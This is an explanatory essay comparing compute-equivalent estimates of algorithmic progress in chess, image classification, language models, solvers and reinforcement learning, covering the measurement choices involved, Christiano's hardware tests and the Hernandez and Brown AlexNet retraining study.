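# Comparing Compute-Equivalent Estimates of Algorithmic Progress Across Domains

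## What a compute-equivalent gain is and why domains are compared

Compute-equivalent estimates express an improvement in algorithms as the amount of extra computing power that would have had the same effect. Programs that play chess, label photographs or predict text have improved for decades, partly because of more and faster hardware and partly because of better methods. With both causes measured in one unit, researchers can compare how much each contributed and whether the split differs between, for example, chess engines and language models.

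Published estimates appear to differ widely. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) attributes 49% to 94% of the variation in performance to computing power. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes 25% to 70% of progress in image classification to algorithms. For language modelling, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the share from algorithms at 5% to 40%.

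These percentages are fractions of different things, so the 12% left for everything but computing power in chess doesn't show that algorithms matter less there than in image recognition. Thompson and colleagues regressed performance on computing power, which accounted for 88% of the spread in ratings among 31 observations of chess programs. Erdil and Besiroglu divided up the accuracy gained between pairs of image classifiers, such as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and the later ResNeXt-101. Ho and colleagues similarly divided up the fall in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text.

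### Compute, effective compute and shares

Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses, and researchers count it in at least three ways. For neural networks, the usual count is training FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on real numbers) used to train the model. Ho and colleagues approximate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For game-playing programs and weather forecasts, the count is often a speed, in operations per second. For solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to optimisation or logic problems, it is the running time on a given machine. A training total is a different quantity from a speed, and it covers computation done once, before anyone uses the model, whereas a conventional chess engine computes afresh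 at every move.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method would need to perform as well as the new one. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 7.2 for the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, over earlier designs, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Quoting one number for a method assumes that it saves the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, illustrates this in its newsletter with two curves of capability against compute. The better method shifts the curve to the left, and the shift is the same size everywhere only if the two curves are parallel. If they aren't, the method is a scale-dependent innovation, and its gain should be reported with the amount of compute at which it applies.

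Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from better algorithms since some reference date. The doubling time is how long algorithmic progress takes to double effective compute, or equivalently to halve the compute needed for a fixed score. If algorithms improve at a steady rate and yield a gain of G over t years, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln G years.

If better algorithms bring a compute-equivalent gain of 4 over four years, the doubling time for algorithms is two years. If developers also use 16 times as much physical compute over that period, effective compute grows 64-fold.

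One measure of algorithms' share of progress is the log share, the logarithm of the algorithmic multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total growth in effective compute. If algorithms contribute a factor of 4 to a 64-fold increase, their log share is ln 4 / ln 64, or a third. If progress is measured by an error rate instead, the share can depend on which input changes first. For example, an error rate that starts at 40% and halves with each fourfold rise in effective compute ends at 5%. Adding the better algorithm first lowers the error from 40% to 20%, which is 20 of the 35 points gained, or 57%. Adding the extra compute first lowers the error to 10%, so the algorithm then contributes only 5 points, or 14%. The Shapley share averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could have changed, which here gives the algorithm 36%.

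A regression gives yet another answer. If compute and algorithms both advanced steadily through the four years, compute alone would predict the logarithm of the error perfectly. Its variance share (R²), the fraction of the variation that a regression on compute accounts for, would be 100%, leaving nothing for algorithms. So the algorithmic share of this one history can be anything from zero to 57%, because of differences in method rather than arithmetical mistakes.

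Real data behave in the same way, if less dramatically. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023, against roughly millionfold growth in physical compute. Those two figures imply a log share of about 42% for algorithms, a little above the top of the 5% to 40% range that the same researchers obtain from Shapley shares. (They are wary of the 22,000, and point out that no comparison in their dataset directly shows a gain that large.)

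### Five kinds of score

Before anyone can convert progress into compute, they need a score, and each field has its own.

| Score | What one unit means | Limit | Usual measure of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating (chess, Go) | One point of lead over an opponent; a lead of 100 points predicts an expected result of about 64% | None | Operations per second, or positions examined |
| Classification accuracy (images) | One more test image in every hundred with the right label | 100% | Training FLOP |
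| Perplexity (language) | One more or one fewer equally likely candidate for the next token | 1 in theory; the unpredictability of text sets a higher floor | Training FLOP |
| Solver runtime (optimisation, logic) | One second on a stated machine | Zero; no maximum | The runtime itself |
| GDT_TS (protein structure) | One more per cent of the protein's units close to their measured positions, averaged over four distance cut-offs | 100 | Total operations |

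Elo ratings are calculated from the results of games between players, and a given difference in rating predicts the same expected result anywhere on the scale. The scale has no ceiling, so programs' ratings can keep rising after they pass every human. Thompson and colleagues cite a rating of 3547 for the best chess program of 2021, compared with a human record of 2882. They also find that ten times more computing power is associated with 242 extra Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. The near match may be partly luck, because the Go ratings are converted from players' ranks and handicap stones, and a point obtained that way may not equal a point in chess.

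Accuracy and GDT_TS both have a maximum of 100, and a one-point gain near the maximum is not equivalent to one lower down. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the remaining errors, while raising it from 98% to 99% removes half. The compute needed to gain one more point therefore depends on the starting level. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the pace of algorithmic progress in image classification can differ by around a factor of ten depending on whether the target accuracy is easy or hard to reach.

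The more basic problem in protein structure prediction is that hardly any papers report compute. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured, and could extract compute figures for only five systems. Their estimate of 6.7 GDT_TS points for each tenfold increase in compute is based on those five.

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average prediction loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Equal ratios of perplexity correspond to equal differences in loss, so a fall from 40 to 20 is the same improvement in loss as a fall from 20 to 10. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and its data, normally include a constant for the part of the loss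 that no model can remove. Ho and colleagues generally omit the constant because they can't estimate it well from their data, and they report that this doesn't change their doubling times in practice. Tokenisation also adds noise, because two models that split the same text into different tokens have slightly different prediction tasks.

Runtime is the easiest measure to use because it needs no conversion. If a new solver finishes in a ninth of the time on the same machine, it saves a factor of nine in compute. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison by Koch and colleagues (2022) in which solvers for linear programs became 9 times faster between about 2001 and 2020, and solvers for mixed-integer programs, where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, became 50 times faster. Hardware contributed a further factor of 20. The ratio can't be calculated when the old program never finishes. In one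 recent benchmark, 62% of the problems had once needed more than 24 hours and later took 104 seconds on average. For those problems, 24 hours is only a lower bound on the old time.

### Doubling times on one axis

Ho and colleagues chart many of these results by how long algorithms take to double effective compute in each domain. Dots mark central estimates or ranges, triangles mark doubling times for problems of different sizes (from a thousand to a billion), and a dashed line marks the two-year doubling of Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware. They conclude that algorithms often double effective compute every one to two years, with wide variation, and that language modelling, at 8.4 months, is among the fastest domains. In a summary for general readers, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a single definition of the gain being measured, the increase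 in scale that would match a given performance without the innovation.

The points all use the same definition but rest on different kinds of measurement, which makes them harder to compare. The figure for language modelling comes from a curve fitted to more than 200 model evaluations, while the solver figures come from timing programs. Sherry and Thompson (2021), another source for the comparison, surveyed over a hundred families of algorithms and found that the pace of progress depends on problem size. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, the comparison uses Dorner (2021), which counts the samples of experience a program needs rather than the operations it performs. A method that halves the number of samples may use more computation on each.

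Two teams estimated the rate of algorithmic progress in image classification and got different results. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained newer networks until they matched AlexNet and found that the compute required halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated a halving time of nine months. Their 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the two results are compatible, but the central estimates differ by almost a factor of two. A gap of that size between two domains would therefore be weak evidence that algorithms improve faster in one of them.

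Similar estimates can also mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay on large language models, argues that three published halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months describe three different developments. Two concern the cost of training a model. The third concerns the cost of running one, which the essay says has fallen mostly because of distillation, the practice of training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

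These rates matter in practice because people who forecast AI progress use them as inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI systems can complete, using measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It assumes that the growth rate of task length equals a constant multiplied by the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithms. Solving for algorithms gives 1.265 in natural-log units per year, or a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a confidence interval from roughly 2 to 37. The estimate calls for caution because the constant comes from only two families of models. If compute grows more slowly in future, the forecast will depend more on the algorithmic term.

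Epoch AI's newsletter describes a similar dependence in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems that automate AI research would improve themselves faster and faster. Several analyses of this idea assumed that software efficiency triples each year, a rate taken from Ho and colleagues. The newsletter's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Using the higher rate in the same models makes an explosion look considerably more likely, though the newsletter also argues that the models neglect how much of the measured progress depends on growing compute.

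The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers, uses the same paper on language models for its estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly 2 to 6 times per year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Those bounds correspond to doubling times of 12 and 4.6 months, close to the 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months in Ho and colleagues' paper. The paper measured perplexity on three collections of text between 2012 and 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The report applies the range to general-purpose AI up to 2030. Over four years, the lower rate would multiply efficiency by 16 and the upper rate by about 1,300. The report's illustration is that progress at the upper bound could cut the compute needed for a given capability by 10 to 100 times by 2030, which is well below what that bound implies.

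## Compute saved at a fixed score and score gained at fixed compute

A plot of performance against the logarithm of compute, with one curve for an old method and one for a new method, shows both measures. The horizontal distance between the curves at a given score shows the fixed-score saving, which is the ratio of the compute the old method needs to the compute the new one needs to reach that score. This ratio appears as a distance because the compute axis is logarithmic. The vertical distance at a given amount of compute shows the fixed-compute gain, which is the rise in score from replacing the old method with the new one.

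In a hypothetical example, an old chess program has an Elo rating of 1000 + 240 log₁₀(C), where C is compute in some fixed unit, and a new one has a rating of 1000 + 300 log₁₀(C). With 1,000 units, the old program is rated 1720 and the new one 1900, so the gain at fixed compute is 180 points. The old program would need 10^3.75 units, or about 5,600, to reach 1900, so the compute saving at that score is a factor of 5.6. With 100 million units, the ratings are 2920 and 3400, a gain of 480 points. The old program would need 10 billion units to reach 3400, so the saving is a factor of 100.

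Drawing score against the logarithm of compute as a straight line is a simplification, but it has some experimental support. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) cites experiments on the board games Hex, Connect Four and Pentago in which Elo ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, within a certain range.

Few published comparisons include two complete curves. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe a procedure that doesn't require them. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a language model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a calculator, but the published results used different tests with different units. Their procedure finds the score p* of an improved model trained with compute C, then estimates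 the compute C′ at which an ordinary model would also score p*. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Both models must make the best use of their compute, because a badly tuned old model would exaggerate the new technique's benefit. The data often support only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small language model that can use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outscored the much larger GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training used 20 times as much compute, so they put Toolformer's gain on those tests at more than 20-fold.

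### Rescaling the score

The saving has a great advantage over the gain because it doesn't depend on the units of the score. Let f(C) be the old method's score with compute C, and g(C) the new method's. The saving at a score s is f⁻¹(s) / g⁻¹(s), where f⁻¹(s) and g⁻¹(s) are the amounts of compute the old and new methods need to score s. If we replace every score s with φ(s), where φ is any function that always increases, two systems that both scored s now both score φ(s). Their compute hasn't changed, so the ratio stays the same. The gain, however, changes from g(C) − f(C) to φ(g(C)) − φ(f(C)), which can be any positive number if the new method scores higher.

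Elo ratings can be rescaled naturally in this way because a rating predicts a player's expected result against any given opponent. Here are the two invented programs on both scales, with an opponent rated 1900.

| | 1,000 units of compute | 100 million units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old program's rating | 1720 | 2920 |
| New program's rating | 1900 | 3400 |
| Gain in rating | 180 points | 480 points |
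| Old program's expected result | 26.2% | 99.72% |
| New program's expected result | 50% | 99.98% |
| Gain in expected result | 23.8 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| Compute the old program needs to match the new one | 5.6 times as much | 100 times as much |

As compute grows, the new program's advantage more than doubles in Elo points but nearly disappears in expected results, because both programs end up beating this opponent almost every time. The bottom row is the same on either scale.

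Any share calculated from gains has the same problem. Suppose progress consisted of moving from the old program with 1,000 units to the new program with 100 million. The score rises by 1,680 Elo points, of which the new program contributes 180 (11%) if it is introduced before the extra compute and 480 (29%) if it is introduced afterwards. On the scale of expected results, its share is instead larger if it is introduced before the extra compute (32%) than afterwards (0.4%).

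*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places AI models on a single capability scale that its data determine only up to a shift and a stretch. These linear rescalings do not change an algorithm's share of the capability gained, because a shift cancels out of every difference and a stretch multiplies the part and the whole equally. But the paper uses an S-shaped curve to link capability to the score on any one benchmark (a standard test), so converting capability into a benchmark score is a non-linear rescaling and does change the share.

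The same difficulty arises in describing the gains from extra compute. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers expressing the gain in ability from a tenfold increase in effective compute either as a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals or as about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. These can't both hold at every level of ability. By the post's figures, in a profession of two million people, moving from the median to one standard deviation above it improves a person's rank from 1,000,000 to about 300,000, a factor of three. Moving from three standard deviations to four improves it from 2,700 to 63, a factor of 43. A steady gain in standard deviations is therefore an accelerating gain in rank. The author prefers standard deviations but says ranks may work better near the top of the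 human range.

One solution is to use compute itself as the score. Hilton and colleagues did something similar for video games, where points may not track skill evenly. They note that in StarPilot, a shooting game, an AI player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. They therefore replace the game score with "intrinsic performance", the minimum compute needed to reach that score with a model of any size in a given family. The same idea connects the two distances. If every system's score is the logarithm of the compute the old method would need to match it, the old method's curve is a straight line by construction. When the new method with compute C matches the old method with compute C′, the vertical distance between their curves at C is log(C′/C), the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain. The compute-equivalent gain is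 therefore also a fixed-compute gain when the old method sets the units of the score.

Changing the units of a test's scores does not change the estimate of compute saved, but a different test may rank the same systems differently. For InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained to follow human instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many more. No conversion rule can reconcile these figures, because they are savings on different tasks.

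### Parallel and non-parallel curves

The saving is a single number only if the new method's curve is the old one moved sideways. If the saving is a factor G at every score, then the new method with compute C always does as well as the old method with compute G × C, or g(C) = f(GC). On a logarithmic axis, that is the old curve shifted left by log G. The curves may bend, provided that they bend in the same way at the same score. (An equal vertical distance everywhere isn't enough, unless the curves are straight. Where a curve flattens out, a given number of points takes more compute to make up.)

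When the curves are parallel in this sense, an algorithm saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a researcher who knew this in advance could test the algorithm at just one scale. They would have to test a scale-dependent algorithm at many scales, because a method that saves a factor of 2 in a small training run might save a factor of 1,000 in a large one.

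The lines for the two invented chess programs diverge, with a slope of 240 for the old program and 300 for the new one, so the compute saving depends on the starting point. If the new program uses compute C, the old program needs C^1.25 to match it, a saving of C^0.25. That is 5.6 at 1,000 units and 100 at 100 million. If the old program uses compute C instead, the new program matches it with C^0.8, a saving of C^0.2. At 1,000 units the old program is rated 1720, which the new program reaches with about 250 units, a saving of 4.0. The two savings at 1,000 units differ because they are horizontal distances between the lines at different ratings, 1900 for the 5.6 and 1720 for the 4.0.

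Published definitions differ on this point. Davidson and colleagues start from the improved model's score and ask how much compute the ordinary model would need to match it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from the old method with compute C and define a function f(C) such that the new method needs only C/f(C) to reach the same score. This f is different from the score curve above. They call its value at one chosen level of compute a multiplier, and argue that researchers should distinguish the function from the multiplier. The function can be undefined at some scores, for example when the old method levels off before reaching them.

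The distinction matters because a multiplier can grow even when the algorithm doesn't improve. If the owners of the new chess program buy ten times as much compute and leave the program unchanged, its compute saving over the old program rises by a factor of 1.8 (10^0.25).

Gundlach and colleagues make the same argument about language models. They found that transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the earlier LSTM design to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower, better one. They then imagine a series of transformers trained with exponentially growing compute, all using a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. They extrapolate that the series' compute saving over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its saving over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress measured against ordinary transformers is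 zero. Anyone quoting a rate of algorithmic progress therefore needs to name the old method as well as the level of compute.

### Christiano's two tests

In a 2021 forum post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a pair of experiments and offered prizes of up to $10,000 to anyone who would run them. He wanted to separate the chess progress due to better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He thought public data were enough to separate hardware from software, but not to isolate the effect of adaptation.

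- **The old-hardware test.** Run the old program on the machine its authors wrote it for, and find how little compute the new program needs to equal it.
- **The new-hardware test.** Run the new program on its own modern machine, and find how much compute the old program needs to equal it.

The old-hardware test measures how far software has improved at the task the old program's developers faced. Christiano notes that it understates what researchers could have achieved on small machines, to the extent that they stopped working on them. To limit this, he would allow any modern program that runs well on tiny computers, even if it isn't the best on large ones. The new-hardware test measures that improvement together with the adaptation to bigger machines. If the old hardware is 1,000 units and the new is 100 million, the invented programs give a 4-fold saving on the old-hardware test and a 100-fold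 saving on the new-hardware one.

Comparisons that run both programs on the same machine usually give a result between Christiano's two numbers. On the old machine, the old program needs 5.6 times the compute to match the new program's score. The new program could match the old program's score on the new machine with one-fortieth of the compute. Christiano expected typical measures of software progress to fall between his two numbers and to be sensitive to the hardware. The estimated rate of progress also depends on the hardware. If the new program came ten years after the old one, the doubling time is five years by the old-hardware test and a year and a half by the new-hardware test. Forethought makes the same point about language models, that a doubling time applies to the level of compute at which it was calculated.

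Economists face a similar choice when they compare prices in two years. The National Academies' *Conceptual Foundations for Price and Cost-of-Living Indexes*, part of a study of the US consumer price index, says a cost-of-living index compares the cost of maintaining the same standard of living in two periods. Similarly, a fixed-score saving compares how much compute two methods need to reach the same standard of play. Both comparisons require choosing which standard to hold fixed. The Laspeyres index prices the basket of goods that people bought in the earlier period at both periods' prices, while the Paasche index does the same for the later basket. The old-hardware test resembles a Laspeyres index because it holds performance at the earlier standard, and the new-hardware test resembles a Paasche index.

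The Laspeyres index is usually higher than the Paasche index, but the National Academies reject the common claim that it must be. Likewise, the definitions don't guarantee that the new-hardware test will give the larger saving. Epoch AI points out that a new method's curve can also be flatter than the old one's. Forethought cites a claimed example, in which filtering a language model's training data helps at small scale but stops being worthwhile with enough compute.

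The earlier standard is easier to use in both fields. Statistical offices can publish a Laspeyres index sooner because they collect prices faster than they learn what people are buying. The old-hardware test needs little compute because the new program has to run on only 250 units. The new-hardware test requires running the old program on 10 billion units, and Christiano warned that this might be prohibitively expensive and leave researchers with rough bounds from a few games.

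Price statisticians also have a standard compromise, the Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. The IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development*, a chapter of guidance for statistical offices, reports general agreement among experts that an index of this type is the ideal. I wouldn't extend the analogy to the chess programs, where the geometric mean of 4 and 100 is 20. Statisticians favor the Fisher index because it approximates the cost of living, and no comparable theory of algorithms makes 20 the right answer. The IMF's more general advice, that the purpose of an index should govern how statisticians build it, carries over better. The old-hardware test is the first place to look for what research achieves without bigger machines, while the new-hardware test is the one needed to find how much compute old software would take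 to reach today's performance.

### From savings to a log share

If physical compute grows by a factor K and better algorithms bring a compute-equivalent gain of G, effective compute grows by K × G, and the log share of algorithms is:

log share = log G / (log K + log G)

The base of the logarithm cancels. With K and G fixed, it also makes no difference which input changed first.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives figures that can be used in the formula. Between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute grew roughly 10,000-fold, and better pre-training algorithms added a further factor of about 80. The log share is therefore log 80 / log 800,000, or 32%. With improvements made after pre-training, the paper puts the growth in effective compute closer to ten million-fold. Counting all of the additional growth as algorithmic raises the log share to 43%.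 The factor of 80 comes from assuming that efficiency tripled every year for four years, not from measuring these two models, so the 32% is only as accurate as that assumed rate.

An input's log share is its share of the growth in effective compute, which may differ from its share of the improvement in performance. The two shares are equal, whichever input changes first, when the curves are parallel and the score rises linearly with log compute. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds b points, better algorithms add b log₁₀(G) points and extra compute adds b log₁₀(K). Dividing either contribution by their sum cancels b and leaves the log share.

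When the lines are straight but have different slopes, as with the chess programs, the log share still matches the share of Elo points gained, but both depend on whether the new program or the extra compute comes first. Hardware grew by a factor of 10^5. The old-hardware test gives a saving of 10^0.6, so the log share is 0.6/5.6, or 11%. The new program contributes the same share of the Elo gain when it arrives before the extra compute (180 of 1,680 points). The new-hardware test gives a saving of 10^2 and a log share of 2/7, or 29%, which equals the new program's share when it arrives afterwards (480 of 1,680 points).

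The log shares match the shares of points in these two tests because each test measures everything along one program's line, where every tenfold increase in compute is worth the same number of points. The new-hardware test converts everything into the old program's compute, where each tenfold increase is worth 240 points, including the two that stand for the better algorithm. The old-hardware test uses the new program's line, where each is worth 300 points. The two same-machine comparisons, with 5.6-fold and 40-fold savings, give log shares of 13% and 24%, and neither equals the share of points in either order.

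When the score doesn't rise in a straight line with log compute, algorithms' log share can differ from their share of the score gained, even if the curves are parallel. In the earlier error-rate example, algorithms had a log share of a third but contributed 57% or 14% of the percentage points gained, depending on whether algorithms or compute was counted first. Chess ratings may follow a similar curve, since one commenter on Christiano's post estimated that doubling compute adds 300 Elo points on very weak hardware but only 30 after about ten doublings. If so, a log share of 30% wouldn't mean that better algorithms supplied 30% of the rating points.

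## Retraining newer models to match an older score

Christiano's old-hardware test has a close counterpart in machine learning. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained newer image classifiers from scratch until each matched AlexNet's score. They found that the training compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

### Matching AlexNet

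Their test was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million images for training. They set the bar at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which means that the right label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. An open-source copy of AlexNet reaches that level. (The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, but papers of the period didn't all test in the same way.)

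Hernandez and Brown then trained open-source versions of later networks, mostly with the suggested settings, and noted how many epochs, or passes through the training images, each needed to match AlexNet's score. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the images per epoch and the number of epochs. AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations per image and trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network whose developers supplied the training figures, needs 0.39 billion and matched AlexNet after 4 epochs. It therefore used about half the operations per image and 22 times fewer epochs, for 44 times less compute. By OpenAI's figures, a machine doing a trillion operations a second would take about three days to train AlexNet and 100 minutes to train EfficientNet-b0 to the same score.

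Five networks each set a new record for efficiency. GoogLeNet brought the compute saving to 4.3-fold in September 2014, MobileNet to 11-fold in April 2017, ShuffleNet to 21-fold that July, a revised ShuffleNet to 25-fold in June 2018, and EfficientNet-b0 to 44-fold in May 2019. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the required compute halved every 16 months, and that Moore's law gave an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. These results are retrospective and cover only image classifiers at one rather low level of accuracy.

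The factor of 44 depends partly on seemingly minor choices such as the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large a correction a network makes after each batch of images. AlexNet kept its original schedule, in which the rate drops tenfold every 30 epochs. With a stepped schedule like this, many newer networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, right after the first drop, so Hernandez and Brown gave every network except AlexNet a smoother schedule. That change alone often increased the measured saving by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. In defense of this unequal treatment, they point out that only AlexNet's developers had tuned their network for AlexNet's level of performance. Further tuning of the others could only have increased the saving.

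The estimate also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had reached 78.8% by epoch 62 and gained only 0.3 points in the other 28 epochs. If its developers had stopped at epoch 62, the compute saving would have been 30-fold, but over seven years that only lengthens the halving time from 16 months to about 18.

To check whether their result depended on the target score, Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at 92.9%, the score of the 2015 network ResNet-50. They found a tenfold reduction in compute over four years, or a halving every 17 months. I would not rely on this check. OpenAI's published list gives the reduction as 10, but it also lists compute of 17 units for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, the network that matched it, which is a ratio of 23. With that ratio, the halving time would be about a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model also implies that the rate depends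 much more on the target score than this check suggests.

### Translation, Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown added four comparisons from other fields. For these, they used published or estimated compute totals instead of retraining any models, and asked how far into its training the newer system had overtaken the older one.

| Old and new system | Score to match | Interval | Saving | Halving time |
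|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, Transformer (base) | 34.8 BLEU, English to French | 3 years | 61-fold | 6 months |
| GNMT, Transformer (big) | 39.92 BLEU, English to French | 1 year | 9-fold | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero's strength at Go | 1 year | 8-fold | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five, its "Rerun" | OpenAI Five's skill at Dota 2 | 2 months | 5-fold | 25 days |

BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with human translations. Seq2Seq used about 4.0 × 10^19 operations to reach its BLEU score. The Transformer's full training run used 3.3 × 10^18, and its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it had matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. Seq2Seq therefore used about 61 times as many operations to reach the same score. But Seq2Seq was an ensemble, several networks whose predictions are combined, which takes much more compute to gain a few points. Part of the 61-fold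 difference may reflect how its developers reached their record rather than how well a single network of that design could do.

AlphaZero needed an estimated 8 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero to reach the same level at Go. This figure combines two estimates: AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less compute, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps.

The Dota 2 comparison is the weakest. OpenAI Five learned the video game over ten months, during which the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks and OpenAI kept altering the network. Rerun trained from scratch on the final version of the game. It needed a fifth of the compute partly because its developers knew at the start what the first team had to find out. Hernandez and Brown say they can't determine how much of the original compute was due to the changing game.

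Converting such a factor to an annual rate magnifies all these problems. A fivefold saving in two months compounds to a factor of 15,625 in a year. OpenAI's own summary gives the interval as three months, which makes the annual factor 625. This one-month difference changes the annual factor 25-fold, but would hardly affect the AlexNet result.

People also choose pairs of record systems in which the second was a striking improvement on the first, so the interval between them tends to contain a jump and leave out the slower periods on either side. In the AlexNet series, the overall trend was a halving of the compute needed every 16 months. The compute halved in less than three months between MobileNet and ShuffleNet, but between ShuffleNet and its revised version it fell at a rate that would take about four years to halve it.

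Hernandez and Brown give a similar warning about their Go and Dota results, which cover short periods and mostly reflect one research group's work. They also note that Go would need only another threefold gain over the following five years to overtake the rate in vision. With no further gain, the eightfold saving would be spread over six years, so the compute needed would have halved every two years rather than every four months.

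### Counting samples in reinforcement learning

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) also held the score fixed, but counted samples instead of operations. Each sample records what happened after an agent (the program being trained) took an action. Dorner read published training curves to find how many samples each agent needed to reach a given score, then fitted an exponential trend to the best result available at each date.

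Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games. For simulated robots it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the agent received the simulator's exact readings, and every 4 to 9 months when it saw only images. Ho and colleagues summarize these results as 5 to 18 months, though the full range is 4 to 24. The Atari estimates vary because they use different older agents' scores as the target. Matching DQN, an agent from 2015, gives a doubling time of 11 months, while matching the stronger C51 gives 18.

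The number of samples matters most for a real robot, which is slow to run and can break. A simulator can produce samples easily. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (Kielak, 2020) showed how much extra computation it can take to reduce the number of samples needed. The standard version of Rainbow, an improved DQN, updates its network once every four actions. Kielak made it update eight times per action, which is 32 times as often. Dorner estimates that this and similar retuning improved sample efficiency more than tenfold. If the improvement were exactly tenfold, the agent would need a tenth of the samples but about three times as many network updates, so it would use more compute overall.

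Kielak also compared the retuned Rainbow with SimPLe, an agent that learns a simulation of the game and practises inside it. After 100,000 actions, each scored higher on 13 of 26 games, so they were about equally good at using samples. But SimPLe reportedly took more than three weeks to train, and Rainbow less than a day on eight processor cores. The hardware may have differed, but SimPLe also made about four times as many network updates, before counting the computation needed to learn its simulation.

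Dorner doesn't think extra computation per sample explains most of the trend. The increase was usually far less than 32-fold, and the DQN variants that dominate the Atari results all used networks of the same size. Many of the sample savings therefore probably saved some compute too, but nobody measured how much. Without a conversion from samples to compute, the doubling times can't be compared directly with the AlexNet result.

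Some of the apparent progress may come from researchers starting to care about how many samples an agent needs. The developers of the old agents mostly cared about the final score, and Dorner couldn't retune those agents. The trends can't last. At the fitted rate for one task, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, an agent would need only a single sample within six and a half years.

### What a fixed old score leaves out

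Retraining is still the most direct design for neural networks. Both networks reach the same score and the researchers count the operations each one used, so they can calculate the compute saving without fitting a scaling law. However, the experiment can only detect improvements that show up at the old score.

VGG-11 finished at about 87% top-5 accuracy, well above AlexNet, but needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach 79.1%, so it counts as a regression by this measure. This happens partly because networks built for higher scores are too large for the old one. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet to suit AlexNet's level, its compute fell by a factor of 2.1.

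The measurement also starts only after someone has first reached the score, so it leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such first achievements make up the larger part of progress. They suggest that scaling up DQN to play Go at the level of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They can't run the experiment to check this guess, but it is why they regard 44 as an underestimate.

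Hernandez and Brown also multiply a 25-fold saving in compute up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs, which gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This applies a saving measured on a small image classifier to systems that play Go and Dota 2. The result holds only if algorithms improved about as much for those tasks and at that scale. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

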